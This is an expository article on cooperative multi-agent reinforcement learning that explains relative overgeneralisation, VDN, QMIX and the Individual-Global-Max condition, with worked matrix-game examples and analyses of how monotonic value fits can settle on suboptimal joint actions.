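# Local-global misalignment in value-decomposition multi-agent reinforcement learning, and order-preserving constraints as a remedy

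## Teams with one reward and separate decisions

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as a city's traffic signals or the machines in a factory, learn by trial and error to act as a team and share a single reward. Each agent chooses its own actions, usually from a partial view of the situation, but the reward depends on what all of them do together. Value decomposition is a widely used family of methods for training such teams. It learns one estimate of how well the whole team will do, computed from a separate score for each agent, so that after training each agent can act on its own score without consulting the others.

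A team can get a poor result even when every agent chooses the action it scores highest, because those actions together may not be the best ones for the team. This problem is called local-global misalignment.

### The shared-reward problem

Researchers usually model such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) lists its components: a set of agents, a set of world states, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, the probabilities of state changes and observations, and one reward function for the whole team. At each step, all agents act simultaneously, and their actions together form a joint action. The world then moves to a new state, each agent receives its own observation, and the team receives one reward.

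Each agent sees only its own history of actions and observations, not the state. Its policy maps this history to an action or to probabilities over actions. The aim is to find the set of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time, often with later rewards discounted. Separate histories make this very hard. Amato notes that solving a finite Dec-POMDP exactly takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas a single decision-maker who sees the full state can solve its problem in polynomial time. Practical methods therefore learn approximate solutions from experience.

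Most of the methods that matter here descend from Q-learning, an algorithm for a single agent. The agent keeps an action value Q(h, a) for each history h and action a, which estimates the return from taking a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. When it takes a, receives reward r and arrives at the longer history h′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

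Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one that uses the reward just received. Deep versions replace the table of values with a neural network and train it to reduce the square of this difference. In epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent takes the action with the highest value, except that with a small probability ε it picks an action at random so that it keeps trying actions it currently rates poorly.

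The true joint value, Q*, is a team's expected return from a joint action if the team acts optimally afterwards. Learning Q* directly, by treating the team as a single agent that chooses joint actions, is difficult because ten agents with five actions each already have nearly ten million joint actions. A central controller would also need every agent's observations at every step. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found that central learners did badly even on fairly simple two-agent tasks. Often one agent learned something useful and the other became "lazy", because its exploration disrupted what the first agent was doing and lowered the team's reward. They compare this to a football team in which the weaker striker learns never to shoot.

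The opposite approach is independent learning, in which each agent runs ordinary Q-learning on its own actions and the team reward, treating its teammates as part of the environment. This is simple and sometimes works well, but the environment changes whenever a teammate learns, so Q-learning's single-agent convergence guarantee no longer holds. The reward is also hard to interpret, because an agent may receive a reward or penalty for something a teammate did out of its sight.

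Most current methods fall between the two and use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use all agents' observations and actions, and even the hidden state. Once training ends, each agent acts on its own history alone. Amato traces the idea through the planning literature on Dec-POMDPs back to the team decision theory of the 1950s, and says that nobody has defined it formally. The approach is attractive in practice because the algorithm can deal with joint actions during training and the trained agents don't need to communicate.

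### Why an agent learning alone avoids the best action

A small game shows what can go wrong. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) used it to compare value-decomposition methods, and it has since become a standard test. Two agents each choose A, B or C once, at the same time, and both receive the same payoff, shown in the table.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
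| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The game lasts one step and has no hidden information or randomness, so the true joint value of each joint action is its payoff. The table shows that both agents should play A.

An independent learner sees only its own action and the reward, not the payoff table. Early in training, its partner acts more or less at random, so the learner's value for A settles near the average of the first row, (8 − 12 − 12)/3, or about −5.33. Its values for B and C settle near (−12 + 0 + 0)/3, or −4. The learner therefore ranks A last, and so does its partner, because the game is symmetric.

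If the partner plays A with probability p, then A gives an average reward of 8p − 12(1 − p) and B gives −12p, so A is better only when p is above 0.375. A uniformly random partner plays A a third of the time, just below that threshold. Once the partner favours B or C, more exploration cannot help, because under epsilon-greedy it plays A with probability ε/3, which stays below 0.375 however large ε is. Each agent's low estimate of A therefore keeps the other's estimate low. If both agents had started out favouring A, they would have kept playing it for any ε below about 0.94.

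This effect is called relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, describe it as a preference for a worse equilibrium over a better one because each agent's part in the worse one does better when the others act arbitrarily. (An equilibrium is a joint action that no agent can improve on by changing only its own action.) They credit the concept to Wiegand's 2004 work on cooperative coevolution, an optimisation technique in which separately evolving populations supply the parts of a solution. Wiegand had shown that learners can get stuck in the worse equilibrium and can also be drawn into it, even when their choices are highly random.

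The same problem can arise with other numbers and without a penalty. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) works through a version with a prize of 3 and a penalty of 6, where the threshold is 0.4. Wei and Luke give a game with no negative rewards. Its best pairing gives 10, but the action needed for that pairing gives 0 with any other partner action, while the safest action gives 0, 6 or 7. Averaged over the partner's actions, the first gives 3.33 and the safest 4.33, which is enough to steer both agents away from the 10.

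The number of actions matters. Suppose that each agent has k actions, joint A earns a reward r, a lone A incurs a penalty c, and every other outcome gives 0. Against a uniformly random partner, A looks worse than the alternatives whenever r is smaller than (k − 2)c. This never happens with two actions. With three, it happens when the penalty exceeds the reward, as it does here. With ten actions and a penalty of 12, it happens for any reward below 96. Wei and Luke also note, without giving the formula, that the effect needs at least three actions per agent and is worse with many, which may be why the small test problems common in the field rarely exposed it.

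Relative overgeneralisation differs from miscoordination, in which two joint actions are equally good and the agents fail to settle on the same one. In miscoordination, the averages are tied and the agents need a convention. The 3×3 game has only one best joint action, and actions outside it have higher averages.

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) compares independent learners with "joint action learners", which observe the other agents' choices and learn a value for every joint action. One of its games has two excellent pairings of actions, a safe but mediocre one, and a penalty for mixing up the two excellent ones. When the penalty was heavy, both kinds of learner almost always ended at the safe pairing. The joint action learners chose actions by averaging their joint-action values, weighted by how often the partner had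 played each action so far, so they judged their own actions by much the same average as the independent learners. Learning joint-action values therefore does not solve the problem unless the agents also stop choosing actions by this average.

One such way is to judge an action by the best result it has ever produced. A then scores 8 and B scores 0, so agents in the 3×3 game choose A. But if rewards vary by chance, an agent that remembers only the best outcome will favour actions that once had a lucky result. Wei and Luke's algorithm starts out lenient, largely ignoring bad results while the agent's partners still play poorly, and gradually shifts towards judging actions by their average results.

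### Value-Decomposition Networks

Since centralised training gives the learning algorithm access to joint actions, one might expect it to remove the problem. Value-Decomposition Networks (VDN), the method that Sunehag and colleagues introduced and the start of the modern line of work, show that it need not. VDN rests on one assumption: the team's value is roughly a sum of one term per agent,

Q_tot(h, a) = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n)

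Q_tot is the joint value, the learned estimate of the team's return. Each Q_i is a utility, a score that agent i's network computes for each of the agent's actions from that agent's own history.

In each training step, the algorithm takes a stored moment of play and adds up the agents' utilities for the actions they took. It then adjusts all the networks together to reduce the squared difference between this sum and a target, which is the team reward plus the discounted sum of every agent's highest utility at the next step. No agent receives its own reward, and nothing ties a utility to any particular return. Amato points out that the utilities Q_i are therefore not, strictly speaking, value functions, since they can take any values whose sum fits the target.

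The sum is attractive because it is easy to maximise. It is largest when each term is as large as possible, so the greedy joint action, in which every agent takes its own highest-utility action, also maximises Q_tot. In the team of ten agents with five actions each, finding this joint action means comparing fifty numbers instead of about ten million.

Sunehag and colleagues tested the idea on seven two-player tasks in small mazes, with ten training runs for each method. Agents with value decomposition did much better than both independent and central learners, whatever other techniques they were combined with, although on one hard map one agent again lagged behind until the two shared network weights. In a task where players fetch objects and carry them home, the learned utilities largely separated the team's rewards by which agent earned them, so an agent's utility rose when that agent was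 about to deliver. A sum suits this task because most of the rewards come from one agent at a time.

The 3×3 game, by contrast, can't be written as a sum. In a sum, an agent's gain from switching from B to A must be the same whatever its partner does. In the game, that switch gains 20 if the partner plays A and loses 12 if the partner plays B or C, so training can only produce a compromise between the two values.

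Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out exactly what the compromise is. They assume that the agents chose independently of one another when the data was gathered, that every joint action occurs in it, and that each agent's observation is enough to identify the state. For a team of n agents who all see the state, the least-squares fit is then

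Q_i(a_i) = (average target when agent i plays a_i) − (n − 1)/n × (average target over all joint actions) + w_i

where the w_i are constants that do not depend on the action and add up to zero across the team. In a one-step game the target is just the payoff. With uniformly random data the overall average is −40/9, or about −4.44, and half of that is −2.22. The utility of A is therefore −5.33 + 2.22 = −3.11, and the utility of B or C is −4 + 2.22 = −1.78. Adding the utilities gives the fitted joint values.

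| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | −6.2 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −4.9 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −4.9 | −3.6 | −3.6 |

The game's best joint action has the lowest value in the fit. Trained networks behave much as the algebra predicts. When Son and colleagues trained VDN on this game for 20,000 steps of purely random play, it valued both agents choosing A at −5.42. The two agents' preferred actions were C and B, which give a payoff of 0 instead of the available 8.

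The formula also explains why centralised training made no difference. Its last two terms are the same for all of an agent's actions, so only the first can affect the ranking. That term is the average over what the partner did in the data, which is also what an independent learner estimates. VDN therefore ranks the actions of this game exactly as an agent learning alone would, and the same threshold of 0.375 applies. *Greedy based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues more generally that a restricted form of joint value can lead to poor credit assignment (a poor division of the team's result among its members), which brings back relative overgeneralisation. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which studied several ways to factor a value network, found something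 similar in Claus and Boutilier's penalty game. The architectures it trained as a "mixture of experts" all got the game badly wrong, because joint actions that bring a penalty outnumbered those that bring a reward and dominated the fit.

However, the averages depend on the data, which depends on how the agents behave. If both agents already favour A and explore with ε = 0.1, each plays A about 93% of the time, and the same least-squares fit now puts A nearly 18 points ahead of B. Wang and colleagues proved more generally that when agents learn from their own current behaviour and explore little enough, VDN's update has at least one fixed point at which they act optimally. The theorem does not guarantee that agents who start by acting at random will reach such a point, and in this game, learning from random play moves them away from it.

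### From team value to individual action

The agents have no conflict of interest. When one agent plays A alone, both lose 12, and when both play A, both gain 8, so an agent that avoids A does not benefit at its partner's expense. Better incentives might help if the agents had competing rewards, but here their incentives are already fully aligned. The problem arises from how the team's value is learned and how it is divided into individual scores.

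A chain of four items connects the value of a joint action to what the agents do: the true joint value, the learned joint value, the utilities and the policies. Each of the three links between them can fail separately.

The link from true to learned joint value fails when the joint action that maximises Q_tot does not maximise Q*. A fit can be inaccurate without failing in this sense. For example, a fit that valued the joint A at 3 and every other joint action at 2 would be wrong in every cell but still lead the team to the right choice. VDN's fit to the 3×3 game does fail, because its highest values are on the joint actions that avoid A.

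The utilities are misaligned with the joint value when the greedy joint action does not maximise Q_tot. This cannot happen when Q_tot is the sum of the utilities. The requirement that the greedy joint action maximise Q_tot is called the Individual-Global-Max (IGM) condition, and QMIX, VDN's best-known successor, meets it with a more flexible way of combining utilities than addition. If an unrestricted network learned the payoff table perfectly while the two agents kept acting on the utilities of independent learners, the joint value would be right, with 8 for the joint A, but the agents would still play B or C. VDN has the opposite problem, because its utilities agree with a joint value that is wrong, so the agents reliably choose the wrong joint action.

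The last link is from utilities to policies. A VDN agent takes the action with the highest utility, so its policy cannot be misaligned with its utilities. Other methods train stochastic policies, which assign a probability to every action, and the function that produces these probabilities is also learned. Misalignment here means that the probabilities rank an agent's actions differently from its utilities, so an agent may play B most of the time even though A has the highest utility.

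## The agreement condition and monotonic mixing

The link between the joint value and the utilities is the easiest in the chain to secure. The form of the mixer, the function that combines the utilities into the joint value, can guarantee this link before training. VDN guarantees it by adding the utilities. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) showed in *QMIX* that a much larger family of mixers also guarantees it.

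### The Individual-Global-Max condition

Rashid and colleagues called the property they wanted "consistency". A year later, Son and colleagues gave it the name that stuck, Individual-Global-Max (IGM). A set of utilities satisfies IGM for a joint value Q_tot if, at every joint history h,

argmax Q_tot(h, a) = ( argmax Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax Q_n(h_n, a_n) )

Here argmax means the action that maximizes a function. The left side is the joint action a central controller would pick after looking at all of Q_tot, and the right side is the greedy joint action.

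This version assumes that every maximum is unique. To allow for ties, Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, read argmax as the set of all maximising actions and require that

argmax Q_1 × … × argmax Q_n = argmax Q_tot

where × forms every combination of one action from each set. In other words, a joint action maximises Q_tot exactly when each agent's part of it maximises that agent's utility.

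In some games, no utilities can satisfy the set version. Suppose two agents get 10 if both play A or both play B, and 0 otherwise. The best joint actions are (A, A) and (B, B), but any combination of individual sets that contains both also contains (A, B), which is worth 0. A weaker requirement is that the greedy joint action be one of the maximisers. Utilities that rank A highest for both agents meet this requirement, and it is enough for the agents to choose a joint action that maximises Q_tot.

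IGM allows the same short search as VDN's sum. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version of the QMIX paper, introduced the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit. In the battle with the most learning agents, 27 agents each control a marine against 30 enemy marines. Each agent has 36 possible actions: four moves, stopping, a null action for dead units and an attack on each enemy. There are about 10⁴² joint actions, but under IGM the algorithm can find the best one by comparing each agent's 36 utilities, 972 in total. It needs this maximum at every training step because the target contains the highest joint value at the next time step. After training, each agent chooses its action by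 comparing only its own 36 utilities.

IGM compares the agents' utilities with the learned joint value, Q_tot, and does not involve the true joint value, Q*. As Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) state in *Beyond Monotonicity*, the agents' combined choice is optimal with respect to the learned Q_tot. IGM does not guarantee that this choice is also optimal under Q*. For example, a VDN network with random starting weights already satisfies IGM, but its agents' choices are arbitrary. Looser descriptions are common. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán (2026) writes that greedy local choice "lands on the global optimum by construction", which holds only when Q_tot peaks where Q* does.

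Suitable utilities can exist even when the result is poor. Son and colleagues call a task factorisable if some set of utilities satisfies IGM for its joint value at every history. The 3×3 game is factorisable. If both agents assign a utility of 1 to A and 0 to the other actions, the greedy joint action is the best one. VDN doesn't learn such utilities when trained from random play.

### Why monotonic mixing guarantees agreement

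Write the joint value as Q_tot = f(Q_1, …, Q_n), where f is the mixer. The mixer is monotonic if raising any one utility, with the others fixed, never lowers the output:

∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

The proof that this is enough takes a few lines. Take any joint action, let q_1, …, q_n be the utilities of its parts, and let m_i be agent i's highest utility. Now replace each q_i by m_i, one agent at a time:

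f(q_1, q_2, …, q_n) ≤ f(m_1, q_2, …, q_n) ≤ … ≤ f(m_1, m_2, …, m_n)

Each replacement raises one input or leaves it unchanged, so the output cannot fall. The last expression is the joint value of the greedy joint action, so no joint action has a higher value. VDN is the special case in which every slope is 1.

The argument does not depend on how well f is fitted, so the guarantee holds throughout training. It does require f to be the same for all the joint actions being compared. So the mixer may change with the situation, but the agents' current choices may affect its output only through their utilities.

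Monotonicity is sufficient for IGM but not necessary, as Rashid and colleagues noted in 2018. Garrido-Merchán gives a small example, the 3×3 game without action C. The payoff is 8 if both agents play A, −12 if only one does, and 0 if both play B. Utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B satisfy IGM. But as in the full game, an agent that switches from B to A gains 20 if its partner plays A and loses 12 if its partner plays B. A monotonic mixer could reproduce the gain only if the agent's utility were higher for A than for B, and the loss only if it were lower, so no monotonic mixer can represent the table. Researchers have since built IGM-complete mixers, which cover every joint value that IGM allows. Hu and colleagues also report that training with even an unconstrained mixer can produce utilities that satisfy IGM when the agents explore almost greedily.

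### How QMIX works

QMIX builds the monotonicity condition into a neural network. It has an agent network for each agent, a mixing network, and a set of hypernetworks, which are networks that output the weights of another network.

An agent network takes the agent's current observation and previous action as input and outputs a utility for each possible action. It is recurrent, carrying a summary of earlier inputs from step to step, so the utilities can depend on the agent's whole history. The agents usually share one set of weights to speed up learning, and the input includes each agent's identity so that different agents can still behave differently.

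The mixing network takes one utility from each agent and outputs Q_tot. For SMAC, Rashid and colleagues used a single hidden layer of 32 units:

Q_tot = w · σ(Wq + b) + c

Here q is the list of utilities, W and w hold the weights, and b and c are biases. The function σ, called an ELU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and bends negative ones smoothly towards −1. Every entry of W and w is zero or positive, while the biases can have either sign. The slope of Q_tot in agent i's utility is then

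∂Q_tot/∂Q_i = Σ_j w_j σ′_j W_ji

where the sum runs over the hidden units j and σ′_j is the slope of σ at unit j. No factor in this sum is ever negative, so the mixer is monotonic whatever values training gives the weights.

The hypernetworks take the global state as input and output the mixing network's weights, which an absolute-value function keeps non-negative. If the state entered the mixing network directly, alongside the utilities, Q_tot would also have to be monotonic in the state, which nothing justifies. With hypernetworks, the weights can vary with the state in any way, so one agent's utility can count heavily in one state and hardly at all in another. Although the agents don't see the global state, the greedy joint action still maximises Q_tot in every state, because the mixer is always monotonic in the agents' utilities.

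The choice of σ also matters because a ReLU, the more usual function, outputs zero for any negative input. With non-negative weights, negative utilities tend to give the hidden layer negative inputs, and a ReLU would then block the training signal to all the agents at once.

Training alternates between play and fitting. The agents play an episode, each using epsilon-greedy exploration on its own utilities. In the SMAC experiments, ε fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps. The algorithm stores the episode in a buffer of the latest 5,000 and draws 32 episodes at random. For every step in them, it feeds the utilities of the actions the agents actually took into the mixer, which gives Q_tot, and compares the result with the target

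y = r + γ max Q_tot(h′, s′, a′; θ⁻)

where r is the team reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next joint actions a′. The symbol θ⁻ stands for an older copy of all the weights, which the algorithm refreshes every 200 episodes so that the target does not shift with each update. Because of IGM, computing the maximum only requires each agent's highest next utility, which goes into the mixer for state s′. The loss is the sum of (y − Q_tot)² over the batch, and one gradient step adjusts the agent networks and hypernetworks together.

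The error in Q_tot reaches agent i's utility only through the mixer, and the push on that utility is proportional to

(y − Q_tot) × ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i

Because the slopes are never negative, a result below expectation lowers the utility of each action the agents took or leaves it unchanged, and a result above expectation raises it or leaves it unchanged. The mixer can divide the correction unequally between agents, but it cannot raise the utility of one agent's action and lower that of another's for the same outcome.

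Once training ends, the mixing network and hypernetworks have no further use.

### What monotonic mixing can represent

A monotonic mixer imposes more than agreement on the best joint action. Rashid and colleagues state the condition for a team whose agents all see the full state. QMIX can represent a joint value if there are utilities such that, for every agent i, every pair of its actions a_i and a_i′, and every choice a_−i by the other agents,

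Q_i(a_i) > Q_i(a_i′) exactly when Q_tot(a_i, a_−i) > Q_tot(a_i′, a_−i)

So each agent's ranking of its own actions must stay the same whatever the others do at that moment. It may depend on what they did earlier, because that can show up in the agent's history. (With partial views, an agent may also rank its actions wrongly because it cannot tell two states apart.)

Two payoff tables from the QMIX papers show what QMIX can and can't represent exactly. In the first, two agents get 0 if both play A, 1 if they play different actions and 8 if both play B. B is better than A for each agent whatever its partner does, so QMIX can represent the payoffs exactly. VDN can't, because the gain from switching to B is 1 when the partner plays A and 7 when the partner plays B. The second table raises the payoff for both playing A from 0 to 2. Each agent now does best by matching its partner's action, so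 the game is non-monotonic and QMIX can only approximate it. With equal weight on all four joint actions, the closest monotonic fit gives 4/3 to each of the three poorer ones and 8 to the best. Rashid and colleagues point out that QMIX still finds the optimal policy and the correct maximum value here.

They explain the limit informally by saying that QMIX cannot represent a value function if an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time. That is true, but the condition is stricter, because it covers the whole ranking. Consider this table of joint values:

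| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 10 | 9 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 5 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 4 | 2 |

A is always the best action for both agents, but agent 1's ranking of B and C depends on its partner's action. This alone prevents QMIX from representing the table, even though a well-trained team would never play B or C.

Utilities can agree with a table of joint values to different degrees. IGM requires only agreement on the best action, meaning that the agents' top actions together form the table's best joint action. Agreement on order means that each agent's utilities rank all its actions as the table does, whatever the other agents play. Monotonic mixing enforces this between the utilities and the Q_tot it produces, except for ties. Agreement on values means that the mixer reproduces every number in the table.

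A team can act correctly when only the weakest of these conditions holds. In Garrido-Merchán's two-action game, VDN can represent neither the values of the joint actions nor their order. On uniformly random data, its least-squares fit gives 0 when both agents play A, −4 when only one does, and −8 when both play B, so it is wrong by 8 in every cell. Agents that follow the fitted utilities still both play A and receive the full payoff of 8, although Garrido-Merchán is right that no amount of data can correct the estimated values.

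### The two-step game

Wrong value estimates start to matter when an earlier decision depends on them. Rashid and colleagues designed a two-step game to show this. In the opening state, only agent 1's action affects what happens next. A leads to state 2A and B leads to state 2B. In state 2A, the team receives 7 whatever the agents do. State 2B has the monotonic payoffs given above (0, 1 and 8). The team earns the most, 8, if agent 1 plays B in the opening state and both agents then play B.

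VDN and QMIX trained for 5,000 episodes with completely random play. This covered every part of the game many times, so any remaining error had to come from limits on what the mixer could represent. The discount factor was 0.99, so payoffs of 7 and 8 at the second step are worth 6.93 and 7.92 at the first.

| | True value | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening state, agent 1 plays A | 6.93 | 6.94 | 6.93 |
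| Opening state, agent 1 plays B | 7.92 | 6.35 to 6.36 | 7.92 |
| State 2A, any joint action | 7 | 6.99 to 7.02 | 7.00 |
| State 2B, both play A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| State 2B, one plays A and one plays B | 1 | 2.31 to 2.33 | 1.00 |
| State 2B, both play B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

VDN ranks the actions in state 2B correctly, so its agents would earn 8 if the game started there. But the sum of per-agent values that best fits these payoffs gives the best joint action a value of only 6.5, and VDN uses that value in the target for the opening state. VDN therefore rates state 2B below state 2A, where the team is certain to earn 7, and agent 1 chooses 2A. QMIX learns the correct values and earns 8.

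Variants of the two methods show that QMIX did better because of its nonlinear mixer. QMIX without the state in its mixing weights still earned 8, whereas a version that could only form a weighted sum of utilities earned 7, as did independent learners and VDN with an added state-dependent term. The game suits QMIX, though, because its payoffs are monotonic and the 7 available in state 2A lies between VDN's estimate and the true 8. If that payoff had been 6, VDN would have chosen correctly.

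The 2020 paper also runs a less tailored test on random one-step games with two to four agents and two to four actions per agent. One joint action gives a reward of 10, and the others give random rewards below 10. Over ten runs, QMIX's highest joint value came much closer to 10 than VDN's. This supports the claim that QMIX gives better targets, because the targets depend on Q_tot only through its highest value. The result does not show how often the agents chose the best joint action.

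The wider range of functions that QMIX's mixer can represent seems to have mattered much less on SMAC. QMIX did far better than VDN on some of the 14 scenarios, with final median win rates of 69% against 1% on one and 49% against 0% on another, but VDN was level or slightly ahead on several others. When Rashid and colleagues plotted the trained mixers from two scenarios, the mixers were close to linear at nearly every time step. They then removed the nonlinear function σ but kept both layers of weights, so the mixer could only form weighted sums. On the three scenarios they examined, this version recovered most of QMIX's advantage and did better than a mixer with a single linear layer, which can represent exactly the same functions. They concluded that the extra layer mainly made the mixer easier to train. Access to the global state also helped. QMIX's lead over VDN is therefore weak evidence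 that SMAC's tasks need nonlinear mixing.

### Flat regions

The monotonicity condition allows a slope of zero, which slightly weakens the guarantee. For example, the mixer Q_tot = Q_1 does not depend on agent 2's utility. Its slopes are 1 and 0, so it is monotonic. If both agents have a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B, the only greedy joint action is (A, A), but (A, B) has the same joint value and therefore also maximises Q_tot.

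The proof above still holds because it shows only that the greedy joint action reaches the maximum, but the set version of IGM fails. Rashid and colleagues, and later Garrido-Merchán, state that the two sides are fully equal when slopes are zero or more, which is slightly too strong. The equality does hold when slopes are strictly above zero, because any agent that plays below its best then lowers Q_tot. The opposite mismatch, in which two actions with equal utilities have different joint values, cannot occur because both actions give the mixer the same input.

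The extra maximisers are harmless when selecting actions by Q_tot and when computing the target, but they can affect learning. Where the slope of Q_tot with respect to an agent's utility is zero, the error does not update that utility, so the agent's ranking of its actions does not change, even if the tied joint actions have very different true values.

A slope of exactly zero is unlikely in a trained QMIX network, because all the weights on an agent's path through the mixer would have to be zero. Slopes near zero are easier to produce, since σ flattens out for strongly negative inputs. A close fit to a non-monotonic game can require such slopes. In the game with payoffs 2, 1, 1 and 8, the closest monotonic fit assigns 4/3 to both of an agent's actions when its partner plays A, even though the agent's utilities rank B above A. A mixer with strictly positive slopes can approach that fit but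 never reach it. The flat region in this game lies well below the maximum, so it doesn't reduce the team's payoff.

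## When a monotonic fit picks the wrong joint action

A monotonic mixer guarantees that the greedy joint action maximises Q_tot, but whether it also maximises Q* depends on which monotonic function training finds. For the payoffs 2, 1, 1 and 8, the closest monotonic function had the wrong values but peaked at the right joint action. In some other games, the closest function peaks at the wrong joint action. In others, it peaks at the right one, but training stops at a worse function.

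### QMIX as a projection

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, split each round of QMIX training into two steps. The first computes a target value for every joint action. The second replaces this table of targets, Q, with the closest table that a monotonic mixer can produce:

ΠQ = the q in M that minimises Σ ( Q(s, a) − q(s, a) )²

The sum runs over all joint actions a in state s, and M is the set of joint values that some monotonic mixer can build from some set of utilities. This step is a projection, meaning that it maps a function to the nearest member of a restricted set.

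This idealised QMIX assumes that every agent sees the full state, every joint action counts equally and the minimisation is exact. Real QMIX takes a limited number of gradient steps on stored experience, in which a joint action counts in proportion to how often the agents took it. The idealisation is useful because it rules out other explanations for a wrong choice. If the projection of the true values peaks at the wrong joint action, more exploration or a larger network will not help.

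For a small game, one can compute the projection by hand. The first step is to rank each agent's actions and require that the fitted value never rise when an agent moves down its ranking. The best fit then matches the payoffs wherever they follow that order and gives conflicting joint actions their common average. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining step, which is to repeat this for every possible ranking and keep the fit with the smallest error.

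In one example game, two agents each choose A or B and earn 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. If both agents rank A first, a monotonic fit can match the payoff of 1 for (A, A), but it cannot assign (B, B) a higher value than (A, B) or (B, A). It therefore gives all three their average, 1/3, for a squared error of 1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9 = 2/3. The other rankings give the same error.

| | (A, A) | (A, B) | (B, A) | (B, B) |
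|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both rank A first | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Both rank B first | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Agent 1 ranks A first, agent 2 ranks B first | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Agent 1 ranks B first, agent 2 ranks A first | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Rashid and colleagues present the first two fits as the only ones. The other two have the same error of 2/3 but are worse for the team. In the third fit, the joint action (A, B) ties for the highest fitted value with two joint actions that earn 1. The agents choose (A, B), which earns 0, because each picks the action with its own highest utility.

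If there are even two solutions, the usual convergence proof for Q-learning does not apply to QMIX. Ordinary Q-learning converges because its update is a contraction, which means that applying it to any two value tables brings them closer together by at least a fixed factor. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, a value table that the update leaves unchanged. In a one-step game the targets are just the payoffs, so every fit listed in the table is a fixed point of the QMIX update, and the update is therefore not a contraction.

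### The 3×3 game, ranking by ranking

The usual example of a monotonic projection that picks the wrong joint action is a 3×3 game between two agents. The reward is 8 if both agents play A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Actions B and C are interchangeable, so only the position of A in each agent's ranking matters. The agents are interchangeable too, which leaves six cases. The table gives the smallest squared error in each case, for the original game and for a version where the reward for both playing A is 6 instead of 8.

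| Position of A in the two rankings | Error, best payoff 8 | Error, best payoff 6 | Payoff of the greedy joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First for both | 288 | 288 | 8 or 6 |
| First for one, last for the other | 315.4 | 277.7 | −12 |
| Last for both | 320 | 259.2 | 0 |
| Middle for one, last for the other | 365.3 | 318 | 0 |
| First for one, middle for the other | 376.8 | 343.8 | −12 |
| Middle for both | 396.8 | 355.2 | 0 |

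When both agents rank A first, the fit matches the 8 exactly. The values of the other eight joint actions, four worth −12 and four worth 0, conflict with the ranking, so the fit gives each of them the average, −6. Each is wrong by 6, so the total squared error is 8 × 36 = 288. When both agents rank A last, the fit matches the four zeros exactly and gives each of the five joint actions that involve A their average, (8 − 48)/5 = −8. The total squared error is then 16² + 4 × 4² = 320.

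The exact projection of this game therefore ranks A first, and its agents would earn 8. Rashid and colleagues state the opposite. The fit they print has −12 throughout A's row and column and 0 elsewhere. Its only error is to value the joint A at −12 instead of 8, which gives a squared error of 20² = 400. They argue that a better estimate for the joint A would add more error on the other joint actions than it would remove. In this game, correcting the estimate removes 400 and adds 288, so their fit is not the minimum. It is also not the best fit with A ranked last.

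However, trained networks do pick the wrong joint action in this game. When Son and colleagues trained QMIX on 20,000 steps of random play, it assigned −8.08 to every joint action involving A and about 0 to the rest. These values almost exactly match the fit with error 320, the lowest-error fit that ranks A last, so training had minimised the error within the wrong ranking.

The table of errors shows why it would stay there. For A to move up an agent's ranking in small steps, the agent's utility for A must at some point equal its utility for B or C. A fit with that tie also belongs to the case where A is in the middle for one agent and last for the other, so any gradual change from the fit with error 320 to the fit with error 288 must pass through an error of at least 365.3. The wrong answer is therefore a local minimum, a point from which every small change makes the fit worse.

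Training probably ends up on that side of the barrier because the mixer acts roughly like a weighted sum before it has learned much nonlinearity. The first updates under random play then lower both agents' values for A, as they do in VDN.

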